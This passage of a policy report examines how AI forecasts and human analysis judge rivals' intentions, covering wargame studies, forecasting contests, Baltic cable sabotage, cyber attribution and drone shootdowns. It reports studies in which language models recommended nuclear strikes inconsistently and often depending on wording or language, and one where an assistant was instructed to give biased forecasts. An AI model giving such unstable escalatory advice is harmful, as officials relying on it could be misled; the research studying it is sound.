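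A model's answer can vary even when the wording of the question stays the same. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, put thousands of questions about nuclear policy to eight models, asking each question five times with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had found similar inconsistency in older models that wrote their own answers.

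Jensen and colleagues also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The additions raised the share of nuclear answers significantly in three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country the model was advising made more difference. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical situations. The gap may reflect real differences in policy, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, or how the models' training data describes North Korea. The study had no correct answers to check against, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

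Language also affects some models' recommendations. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a rival that could not retaliate. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch 40 per cent of the time in English and never in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1's rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most cases in both languages.

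The language the model reasoned in seems to have mattered most. When the question was in English, Claude Sonnet recommended launching 93 per cent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 per cent if told to reason in Japanese. The original figure was 40 per cent, and the only change behind the rise to 93 was an instruction to write out its analysis in English. Because the rival was defenceless and the earlier moves were fixed, Touchent's experiment tests what models advise, not how well they read an opponent. Still, two allies asking the same model the same question in different languages could get opposite advice.

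### Taking a model's advice about a rival

An official who asks a language model what a rival will do next should find out how much the answer depends on what the rival has done so far. The official can then ask what might make the rival behave differently, and by when. This matters most near a deadline, when Payne's models made some of their worst forecasts and officials may be least able to check them.

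The model's reasoning may be more useful than its forecast. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2 might be desperate but did not change its prediction, and a person reading the full assessment could have noticed the mismatch and corrected the forecast. The mismatch is easier to spot with hindsight, though. Payne's models wrote about 2,400 words per turn, and an official would have to pick out the one remark that mattered.

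An official can easily check whether a model's advice is stable by asking again in different words. If the model recommends negotiation when the crisis is described in terms of gains and a show of force when it is described in terms of losses, its advice depends largely on the wording. Stable advice is not necessarily right. League and Dawson point out that every run of a model shares the same biases, so a thousand runs show precisely what it tends to recommend without making the recommendation more accurate. A second model may help, but only if its mistakes differ from the first one's.

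These simulations do not show that a model would push a government into war. Payne's models won by gaining territory, and no person reviewed their choices before they took effect. The same model might give calmer advice to a minister who had not told it to win, or the minister might reject its advice. In George Mason's game, the people playing China thought the problem was too much caution.

The simulations also do not show that models read rivals worse than people do. Payne had no human forecasts to compare with the models', and human analysts have also missed attacks because a rival had held back before. All the rivals in his games were models, sometimes copies of the model making the forecast, so the error of 85 points is weak evidence of how well Claude would predict a human leader. A better test is to ask models and people the same questions about real events and compare their accuracy.

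## Forecasting contests and laboratory studies of people working with AI

In forecasting contests, people and machines answer the same questions about real events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is clear. Laboratory studies make a similar comparison using tasks whose answers the researchers already know. Both methods show whose answers were right, which most wargames do not.

### Keeping score

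A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens. If f is the probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then:

Brier score = (f − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, confident mistakes raise the score disproportionately. Giving 60 per cent to something that does not happen scores 0.36, and giving it 90 per cent scores 0.81. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Some contests add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so figures from different contests are not always comparable.

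Suppose an analyst and a program forecast whether the rival in the invented island dispute will recall its ambassador this week and whether it will close its airspace. The rival recalls its ambassador but does not close its airspace.

| Forecaster | Ambassador (happened) | Airspace (did not happen) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 40%, scores 0.36 | 10%, scores 0.01 | 0.185 |
| Program | 80%, scores 0.04 | 50%, scores 0.25 | 0.145 |
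| Average of the two | 60%, scores 0.16 | 30%, scores 0.09 | 0.125 |

The averaged forecast beats both because the analyst and the program made their big mistakes on different questions. If the analyst had also said 50 per cent about the airspace, her mean score would have been 0.305 and the averaged forecast's 0.205. The average would still have beaten the analyst, but the program alone would have done better, at 0.145. A pair can therefore do better than the human but worse than the machine when the human makes the same mistakes as the machine and larger ones of her own.

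### Pairs that lose to the machine

Laboratory studies suggest that this is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of results. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but were 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

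The losses came from decision tasks, in which participants chose between fixed options. On tasks such as writing or making images, people working with AI did slightly better than either alone, though the difference could be due to chance. Judging whether a fleet is on exercise or about to land troops is a decision task, while listing possible explanations for its voyage is closer to a writing task.

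The result depended even more on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were the better of the two, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One team used the same design for several tasks, with a program that was 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the program's help, so they would have done better to copy its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the program.

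Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. The people judging hotel reviews did not know when to do so. If their errors and the program's were independent, the two would have disagreed about roughly 48 reviews in every 100, and the program would have been right about 33 of those. The overall accuracy of 69 per cent implies that people ended up with the right answer on only about 29 of the 48.

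People made the final choice in more than 95 per cent of the human-AI combinations, as they do with AI decision-support systems. Showing people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

No government would let software decide whether to put nuclear forces on alert. For decisions like that, the most important comparison is between people with AI and people without it, and people did better with AI. For an estimate, using the program alone is also an option, because an agency could send the program's figure straight to the minister instead of having an analyst adjust it first. These results suggest that the adjustment will help where analysts are better than the program and do harm where they are worse. In an unfamiliar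 crisis, the agency may not know whether the analyst or the program is better.

Many of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a test of AI alone, so the second comparison rests on a small part of the evidence. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but the experiments also differed in other ways that might explain this. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors.

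### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) describe SAGE, the system they entered in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. From April to November 2019, SAGE's 547 forecasters answered 398 questions on subjects such as elections, battle deaths, disease and the price of petrol in Nairobi. SAGE showed many of them forecasts from simple statistical models that extrapolated from past figures, then combined the human and model forecasts. A control group of 538 people from the same pool answered the questions without machine forecasts.

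SAGE's best method had a Brier score of 0.3065, an improvement of about 10 per cent on the 0.3398 of the best method that used the control group alone. The version of the Brier scale used here runs from 0 (best) to 2.

Only part of the improvement can have come from the models. Benjamin and colleagues got 31 per cent of it by applying their formula for blending human forecasts to the control group, and another 66 per cent by adding SAGE's own forecasters, which roughly doubled the number of people. About two-thirds of the added forecasters could see the models' forecasts, which may have helped them, but larger crowds tend to forecast better anyway. Adding the models' forecasts directly to the blend supplied the last 3 per cent. In a separate analysis, the blended forecasts of people who could see the models' forecasts were 6 per cent more accurate than those of people who could not, a difference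 that could be due to chance.

Benjamin and colleagues concluded that the models helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. They compared the best quarter of scores in each group, however, rather than people identified as skilled beforehand, so the result may not show that skilled people know when to overrule a machine. Scores also varied most in the group that saw a single model's forecasts, so the model may have improved some people's answers and worsened others'. Half an hour of training in probability and in how far to trust the models seemed to help more than the models did.

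The best model was about as accurate as the best blend of human forecasts. Usefully, the two did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. But the team had little success in predicting which would do better on a given question. It trained a program to pick out the model forecasts that would beat the human blend, and the program scored 0.60 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50.

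Fewer than half of the questions came with a series of past figures for the models to extend. Benjamin and colleagues consider such models ill-suited to rare events and to situations that have changed in ways the past figures do not reflect, and a crisis usually involves both.

### An assistant told to be wrong

Language models can attempt a question with or without past figures. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested them as assistants to 991 people recruited online. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that was not supposed to make forecasts. In November 2023 everyone predicted the values of six quantities at the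 end of December, and the researchers measured how far each answer was from the actual value.

Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants reduced errors by about a quarter, and the biased one did at least as well as the good one. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, largely explains why the good one did no better. When that question is excluded, the good assistant reduced errors by 41 per cent and the biased one by 29 per cent.

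Even a biased assistant may help people who have no idea how large a number should be, because its guess gives them a starting point. But *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The results are less reassuring on the two questions closest to international politics. When people predicted how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean, the good assistant halved their average error. The biased assistant, whose own forecast was nearly six times the true number, barely reduced it. On the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble, people with the biased assistant did slightly worse than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. Bad advice may therefore harm forecasts more on some subjects than the overall average suggests.

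The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows only that a stronger assistant helped more than a weaker one that would not forecast. It also did not compare the assisted people with GPT-4 Turbo alone on the same scoring, so it does not show whether the people added anything to the assistant's forecasts.

How people use an assistant probably matters too. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment with 78 people in 26 teams. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little thought, some used it to check their own guess, and others worked through the problem with the model. Participants developed these habits on their own, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a habit from the ability of the people who had it.

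### How accurate the machines are now

Language models have since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary contest questions. The clearest evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Both teams answer the same questions in the same period, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus scores the comparison on its own scale, on which zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better.

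| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap between professionals and bots in the last two seasons was too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place that September in a separate Metaculus contest with hundreds of entrants.

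A second source is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on the test's dataset questions, which ask about figures such as share prices or counts of political violence. The test's market questions come from public forecasting platforms and more often concern one-off events. By July, one system, built by the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on these.

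As recently as spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059. That is roughly the difference between giving an event that happens an 80 per cent chance and giving it a 76 per cent chance.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the July result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams do better. The institute accepts that its comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. The Metaculus contests do not have this problem and produced much the same result.

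Another objection is that entrants can copy the market. ForecastBench gives them the current market price with each market question, and an earlier model's forecasts had matched those prices almost exactly. In a pseudonymous forum post, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that by August none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price they received. The test may therefore show little about how well models or superforecasters would forecast without a price. A minister can look up betting odds on a war, but the bettors have not seen the latest intelligence.

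Neither the institute's July results nor Metaculus's spring analysis scores geopolitical questions separately, but the spring analysis does break results down by question form. The bot team did better than the professionals on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which are more like the ones officials ask in a crisis. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. The evidence therefore supports parity on a broad mixture of public questions, and probably on many geopolitical ones, but nobody has shown parity on questions about crises between states.

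The best machines now match the best people, so they probably outperform most analysts on questions of this kind. If the laboratory studies are a guide, an analyst who adjusts such a machine's forecast will make it worse more often than better. But professionals and bots still seem to make different mistakes. In the spring the professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so an average of the two teams might have beaten both. Adding forecasters does not always help. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster can still add more than a stronger one if its errors are different.

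### From forecasting events to reading intentions

Forecasting contests need questions whose answers everyone can check, such as "Will the rival land troops on the island by 30 June?" Whether the rival wants the island can't be checked in this way. If a machine gives a landing a 5 per cent chance and none takes place, the rival may never have wanted the island, or it may have wanted it badly but feared the consequences. The forecast is equally good in both cases, but a government that relaxes its guard would be safe only in the first.

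Leaders also need to know how a rival would respond to each of their options. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at the institute thought that AI had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions. Even accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. For example, war may be more likely in weeks when a government puts its forces on alert, partly because governments do this when they already expect war. A forecast based on that pattern does not tell a leader whether an alert would provoke war. No one can score the forecast for an option the leader rejects, because its condition is never met.

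The Brier score is also a poor measure of forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that a rival prepares an attack in one week out of 1,000. A forecaster who says zero every week misses the only attack and still averages 0.001, which is almost perfect. A forecaster who says 90 per cent in the week of the attack and 5 per cent in every other week averages 0.0025, two and a half times worse. Most ministers would rather have the second forecaster. The score penalises a miss and a false alarm of the same size equally, but a government may consider the miss worse.

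Machines may have an advantage in speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company writes that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. But analysts in a crisis must also revise their judgements quickly. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a 2025 study, EvolveCast, which found that language models usually changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived. Newer models may do better. If they do not, they share the slowness to revise beliefs that Jervis found in people, and would be little help to an analyst who clings to a theory.

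The largest gap in this evidence is deception. No published contest appears to have tested human or machine forecasters against an opponent with a secret plan and a reason to mislead them. Good Judgment, for example, describes a test in which the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, largely by relying on market prices, and the superforecasters did better. But the Federal Reserve usually tries to prepare people for its decisions, whereas a government planning a surprise attack tries to hide its plans.

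Researchers cannot easily fill the gap with old crises. A language model's training data includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended, so a correct answer about it is little evidence that the model can forecast. Even with recent events, a system may find the outcome when it searches online, so *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against claims of parity with human forecasters that rest on questions already resolved.

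The skill most likely to carry over from contests is the use of base rates. A machine can search decades of records for voyages like that of the nine ships and count how many ended in a landing, which few duty officers have time to do. Someone has to decide which past voyages are similar enough to include, and for an invasion there may be only a handful of them. Harassment at sea and cyber intrusions happen far more often, so a machine has many more cases to count.

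## Evidence from confrontations short of armed conflict

A machine can learn from frequent events only if somebody later finds out what each one was, and in confrontations short of armed conflict often nobody does. A government cannot hide an invasion, but it can use an ageing merchant ship to cut a cable, keep the damage small and deny responsibility. Officials in the affected country have to judge who was responsible, whether the act was deliberate, and whether it was part of a campaign.

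Misjudging an incident short of armed conflict usually does less harm than misjudging an invasion, but officials have many more chances to do it. They may mistake an accident for sabotage and punish a government that did nothing, or dismiss real sabotage as an accident and give the culprit a reason to try again.

### Damage to undersea cables

Most large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed, so software can quickly list those that were near a cable when it failed. On 2 January 2026 a cable between Latvia and Lithuania broke. Tracking data showed four ships crossing it that day on their way to the port of Liepaja, according to Reuters' *Latvia Finds No Link Between Ship and Baltic Cable Breach* (2026). Latvian police examined the anchor, equipment and logs of a ship in the port and found nothing to connect it with the damage. A ship's presence above a cable shows only that it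 could have caused the break.

The table combines Malay Mail's *Baltic Sea cable sabotage timeline* (2026) with later court rulings on four earlier incidents.

| Date and ship | Evidence about the ship | Finding on intent |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Yi Peng 3 | Position matched the time and place of both breaks | Swedish inquiry found no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing |
| December 2024, Eagle S | Dragged its anchor across five cables | Prosecutors alleged negligence, not intent |
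| January 2025, Vezhen | Owner said the anchor dropped in high winds and may have hit the cable | Swedish prosecutor ruled it an accident |
| December 2025, Fitburg | Finnish authorities caught it with its anchor in the water | Court found sabotage, but the defendants can appeal |

The Eagle S and the Fitburg would have looked much alike on a tracking screen. The Eagle S dragged its anchor for nearly 60 miles. *Helsinki Court Dismisses Charges in Case of Cable Damage* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) reports that a Helsinki court found that the mechanism securing the anchor had failed. The court's notice, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (Helsinki District Court, 2025), states that nobody had accused the officers of damaging the cables on purpose. The court dismissed the charge because Finnish criminal law did not apply. An appeal court has since overturned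 that ruling and sent the case back, according to the Lithuanian report *Kabelių sabotažas Baltijos jūroje* (tv3.lt).

The Fitburg dragged its anchor for about 80 miles, although the anchor's locking mechanism worked. Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable damage* reports that investigators found the crew had secured the anchor when they left St Petersburg, and that marks on the seabed led back towards Russian waters. The court concluded that someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left those waters. The ship kept dragging it for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact. Euronews' *Finnish court jails Russian captain over Baltic Sea cable sabotage* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. Both men deny the crime.

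People got this evidence by boarding the ship, testing the lock and examining the seabed, but it does not show who wanted the cables cut. Europa Press, which saw the ruling, reports in *Finlandia condena a tres años y medio de cárcel al capitán* that the court had no proof that the captain ordered anyone to lower the anchor. The Austrian tabloid Heute's *Ostsee-Kabel durchtrennt* adds that nobody proved the Kremlin or Russian intelligence was involved. A minister may reasonably suspect Moscow, but ten months of investigation and trial did not establish whether Russia was responsible, which is the question that matters most for relations with it.

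Looking at the incidents together helps only if officials count them carefully. If each of the four incidents is twice as likely with a Russian campaign as without one, and they are independent evidence, together they multiply the odds of a campaign by 16. Without the Vezhen incident, which a prosecutor ruled an accident, the figure falls to 8. Cable accidents are also common. The industry counts 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide and attributes most to fishing gear and anchors. People tend to see a plan behind a rival's scattered acts, so a cluster of broken cables may look more deliberate than it is.

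These cases would make poor training data. If engineers used only cases in which a court had found sabotage, they would have one example, and that ruling might be overturned on appeal. If they labelled every suspicious case as sabotage, they would train the program to predict what officials suspect. A rival could also choose a badly maintained ship so that any damage could be blamed on negligence. The Eagle S's voyage recorder was not working, which would suit a saboteur but might also be expected on a neglected ship.

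### Break-ins to computer networks

Security software can detect unusual traffic, find a hidden program and compare its code with thousands of earlier samples. These findings show analysts what the intruder did and which known group used similar tools. Analysts must still judge the intruder's purpose, which may change. Hersman and colleagues point out that an intruder who broke in to spy can later add destructive software.

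Timing can mislead analysts even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In February 1998, while American forces were gathering for possible strikes on Iraq, someone broke into US military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

In 2018, an attack disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The security company Kaspersky found that a hidden record of the tools used to build the malicious program exactly matched earlier work by North Korean hackers. Its researchers then noticed that this record did not fit the rest of the code, and concluded that someone had forged it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An automated comparison could have pointed to North Korea with great confidence, because the forger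 had copied the feature that such a comparison would use.

A wrong attribution is most dangerous if it leads to the use of force. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes how a state might mistake spying for preparation for a cyber attack and strike first, especially if it found an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis. It also notes that studies using records, surveys and simulations have found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation. These findings are reassuring about ordinary intrusions, but there is no public record of a state finding an intruder in its nuclear command network during a crisis, which is the case that worries analysts most.

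*What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, describes one of the larger simulations, a survey of 2,993 people in the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants advised Green, a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with its rival, Purple. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had set off the crisis and whether Green could respond with cyber operations. Only about 10 per cent of participants wanted to escalate, from 5.5 per cent of Israelis to 16 per cent of Russians. Outside Russia, neither the incident nor the cyber options seemed to change how many wanted to escalate.

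Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations offer a way out of crises, partly because Russians chose to de-escalate more often with cyber options (53 per cent) than without them (49 per cent). That gap could easily be due to chance. The result they mark as significant compares each group with the average for all three countries, so it mostly shows that Russians de-escalated more than others. A critique from the Institute for Defense Analyses also calls the conclusion an extrapolation, because the research was not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis.

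The survey is evidence that cyber incidents do not automatically make the public want war, but it provides little evidence about misattribution because it did not vary how certain people could be about who had attacked them. Officials may also see the danger differently from the public. Jensen and Valeriano cite a study of wargames from 2011 to 2016 in which government players used cyber attacks only after conventional strikes, because they feared that cyber attacks would raise the risk of nuclear war.

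### Fishing boats and coastguards

China uses fishing fleets and a maritime militia to press its claims at sea. In March 2021 the Philippines reported about 220 Chinese vessels at Whitsun Reef in the South China Sea and said militia were aboard. China replied that the vessels were fishing boats sheltering from rough seas.

Software can find boats that are missing from public tracking data. Fernando Paolo and colleagues used it to search satellite radar images, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked. Because so many ordinary fishing boats are untracked, being untracked is a weak sign that a boat belongs to a militia. Spending weeks at anchor without fishing is a better sign. But a boat may fish one month and block a Philippine supply ship the next, and its track does not show whether Beijing means to seize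 a reef or just to keep up the pressure.

Coastguard ships are easy to identify because they carry their government's markings, but analysts still have to judge whether a ship is patrolling, harassing its neighbours or rehearsing a blockade. It may also be testing what the other side can detect. Players in the CSIS wargames similarly used stronger probes when they knew little about a rival's AI.

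A patient rival can enlarge its fleet slowly enough to avoid setting off the detector. Suppose a program raises an alert when the number of boats near a reef is 20 per cent higher than four weeks earlier. A fleet that grows by 3 per cent a week grows by less than 13 per cent in any four weeks, so it never triggers the alert, yet after a year it is more than four times as large. An analyst who compares this year's photograph with last year's would see the change at once.

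Rivals can also fake ship movements. In June 2021 tracking websites showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Someone had faked their transponder signals. Software that relied on the signals alone would have reported a serious provocation that was not happening. Comparing the signals with the webcam footage exposed the fake because the forger had not altered the footage.

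### Deterrence by detection

Some strategists want to use surveillance to prevent such acts as well as to interpret them. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim (2020), in *Deterrence by Detection*, argue that China and Russia are less likely to seize an opportunity if they know that they are constantly watched and that their actions can be publicised. They propose 92 long-endurance drones, half in the western Pacific and half in Europe, at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year. The drones would be easy to see, so that the rival knows it is being watched. Sharp, Mahnken and Sadov (2023), in *Extending Deterrence by Detection*, argue for adding drones to an Indo-Pacific partnership that monitors activity at sea.

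Mahnken and colleagues think the drones need not catch everything, as long as they create enough doubt in the rival's mind. In Jervis's terms, surveillance raises p, the chance of punishment. But CSIS's *Bad Idea* objects that exposure achieves little unless the rival expects a response. If the chance of detection rises from 20 to 80 per cent but governments respond to only one detected act in ten, the chance of punishment rises from 2 to 8 per cent. If they respond to half, it rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The essay accepts that deterrence needs detection, but argues that willingness to respond is harder to secure.

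NATO increased its patrols in the Baltic in January 2025, after a run of cable breaks. Malay Mail lists several breaks between November 2024 and February 2025, then none until the end of December 2025. Surveillance may have deterred saboteurs, or captains may have taken more care with their anchors after seeing other ships seized. The lull may also have been luck, especially since at least one of the earlier breaks was an accident. The patrols did not prevent the Fitburg's voyage, though quick detection helped Finland stop the ship before it left the area.

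The other objection is that surveillance may frighten the state being watched. Hersman and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which might think that any American reconnaissance aircraft was hunting its mobile nuclear missiles, whatever its real task, and so have a reason to prepare them for early use. They add that open monitoring could also calm a crisis by confirming that a rival is not preparing to attack.

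Fear also makes it harder for a government to infer an adversary's intent from an attack on its drones. Mahnken and colleagues would treat interference with the drones as evidence of aggressive intent. An aggressor would want to blind them before it attacked, but a frightened government might also shoot at them. A shootdown is good evidence of aggression only if aggressors are much more likely than frightened governments to shoot. CSIS expects other countries to blame the state that sent the drone.

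### When a rival shoots down a drone

How a state responds to the loss of an aircraft may depend on whether anyone was aboard. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) divided 28 people with military experience into seven small teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan the American response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. For the other three, it carried a crew of four, all of whom died.

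All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams proposed protests, sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one player joked about sending Katunia a bill. If the kind of aircraft made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that those three would be the teams that lost a crew would be 1 in 35.

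The games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of its crew dying. Lin-Greenberg therefore gave 158 American officers a survey with a similar scenario and varied what happened to the pilot. Even when the pilot was rescued, the officers favoured a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of an uncrewed one.

Lin-Greenberg also cites two shootdowns by Turkey in 2015. Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone in October, but after it lost a crewed jet the next month, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Jensen and Valeriano cite Russia's reaction to the jet's loss as an example of restraint, because it used cyber attacks and economic threats against Turkey rather than military force. Scholars can disagree about whether an event was escalation even after having years to study it.

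Using drones may therefore make a misreading less harmful without making it rarer. If a nervous rival mistakes a drone's surveillance for an attack and fires on it, nobody dies and the other side has less reason to retaliate. But the rival may also fire more readily if it expects a mild response, as Lin-Greenberg reports finding in another wargame. Several players in the seven games worried about this and wanted to show that Katunia could not destroy drones without consequences. Katunia followed a script, so the games could not show whether the players' responses would have deterred it.

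### Troop movements that anyone can follow

Companies now publish the kind of tracking that once belonged to intelligence agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* describes how the Chinese company MizarVision uses AI to combine satellite images with signals from ships and aircraft. Just before the Iran war, posts using its material showed two American aircraft carriers moving towards the Middle East and gave the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

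Navies refuel ships and air forces move aircraft routinely, often without intending to signal anything. A viral post can turn these movements into signals that the government did not choose to send. A quiet precaution may then look like a threat, and a leader who reverses it may seem to be backing down. Publicity can also make a government's intended threat more credible to a rival, because someone else has confirmed that the forces are there. In this case the build-up preceded an attack, but the same ships and aircraft could have been part of a bluff.

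American officials also have to interpret the posts, which could be a warning from Beijing, covert help for Iran, or advertising by a young company. Each explanation implies something different about China's intentions. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Chinese state can benefit from such firms and still deny responsibility, much as it can with militia boats. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that Chinese intelligence was trying to look capable after being surprised by the American capture of Venezuela's president.

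Some of the published material may not be genuine. Another Chinese firm, Jing'an Technology, released what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers during the first strikes on Iran. American officials doubted that such firms could intercept these communications, and the company later deleted the recording.

### Fabricated video

The clearest recent example of a fabricated video comes from open fighting, the clashes between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Someone used AI to alter footage of an older press conference so that Pakistan's military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. The investigative group Bellingcat found that the clip had drawn hundreds of thousands of views on X and that several Indian news outlets had reported it as real.

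No public evidence shows that the clip misled an Indian official. Commanders could check their own radar records, and Pakistan could deny the statement. But the public couldn't check those records and had little reason to believe a denial, and people who think the enemy is losing may press their leaders to continue.

Fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence. CSIS observes that governments caught in commercial images already tend to call them manipulated, which weakens any plan to deter a rival by publicizing the rival's actions. Evidence that both sides collect jointly is harder to dismiss. In December 2024 China let officials from Germany, Sweden, Finland and Denmark board the Yi Peng 3 alongside its own investigators, though the Swedish inquiry could not establish whether anyone had damaged the cables on purpose.

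## Analytic tradecraft and other checks: what has been tested

Intelligence agencies had methods for catching misreadings long before they had language models. Most are meant to stop analysts from fitting each new report to the theory they already hold. Psychologists have tested a few of these methods on working analysts, with mostly disappointing results.

### Heuer's matrix

The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The table for the nine ships in the invented island case might look like this:

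| Evidence | Exercise | Show of force | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ships sail towards the island | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Two of them are landing ships | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| They switch off their transponders | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| No extra fuel or medical supplies move forward | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

Silent transponders count against a show of force because a government trying to frighten its neighbour wants its ships to be seen. The first two rows fit every explanation, so the analyst sets them aside. The analyst then counts only the inconsistencies and prefers the explanation with the fewest, in this case an exercise. Heuer gave little weight to supporting evidence because the same fact often supports several theories, as the course of the German ships did in 1940. Finally, the analyst checks how far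 the answer depends on any one item and lists future signs that would change it.

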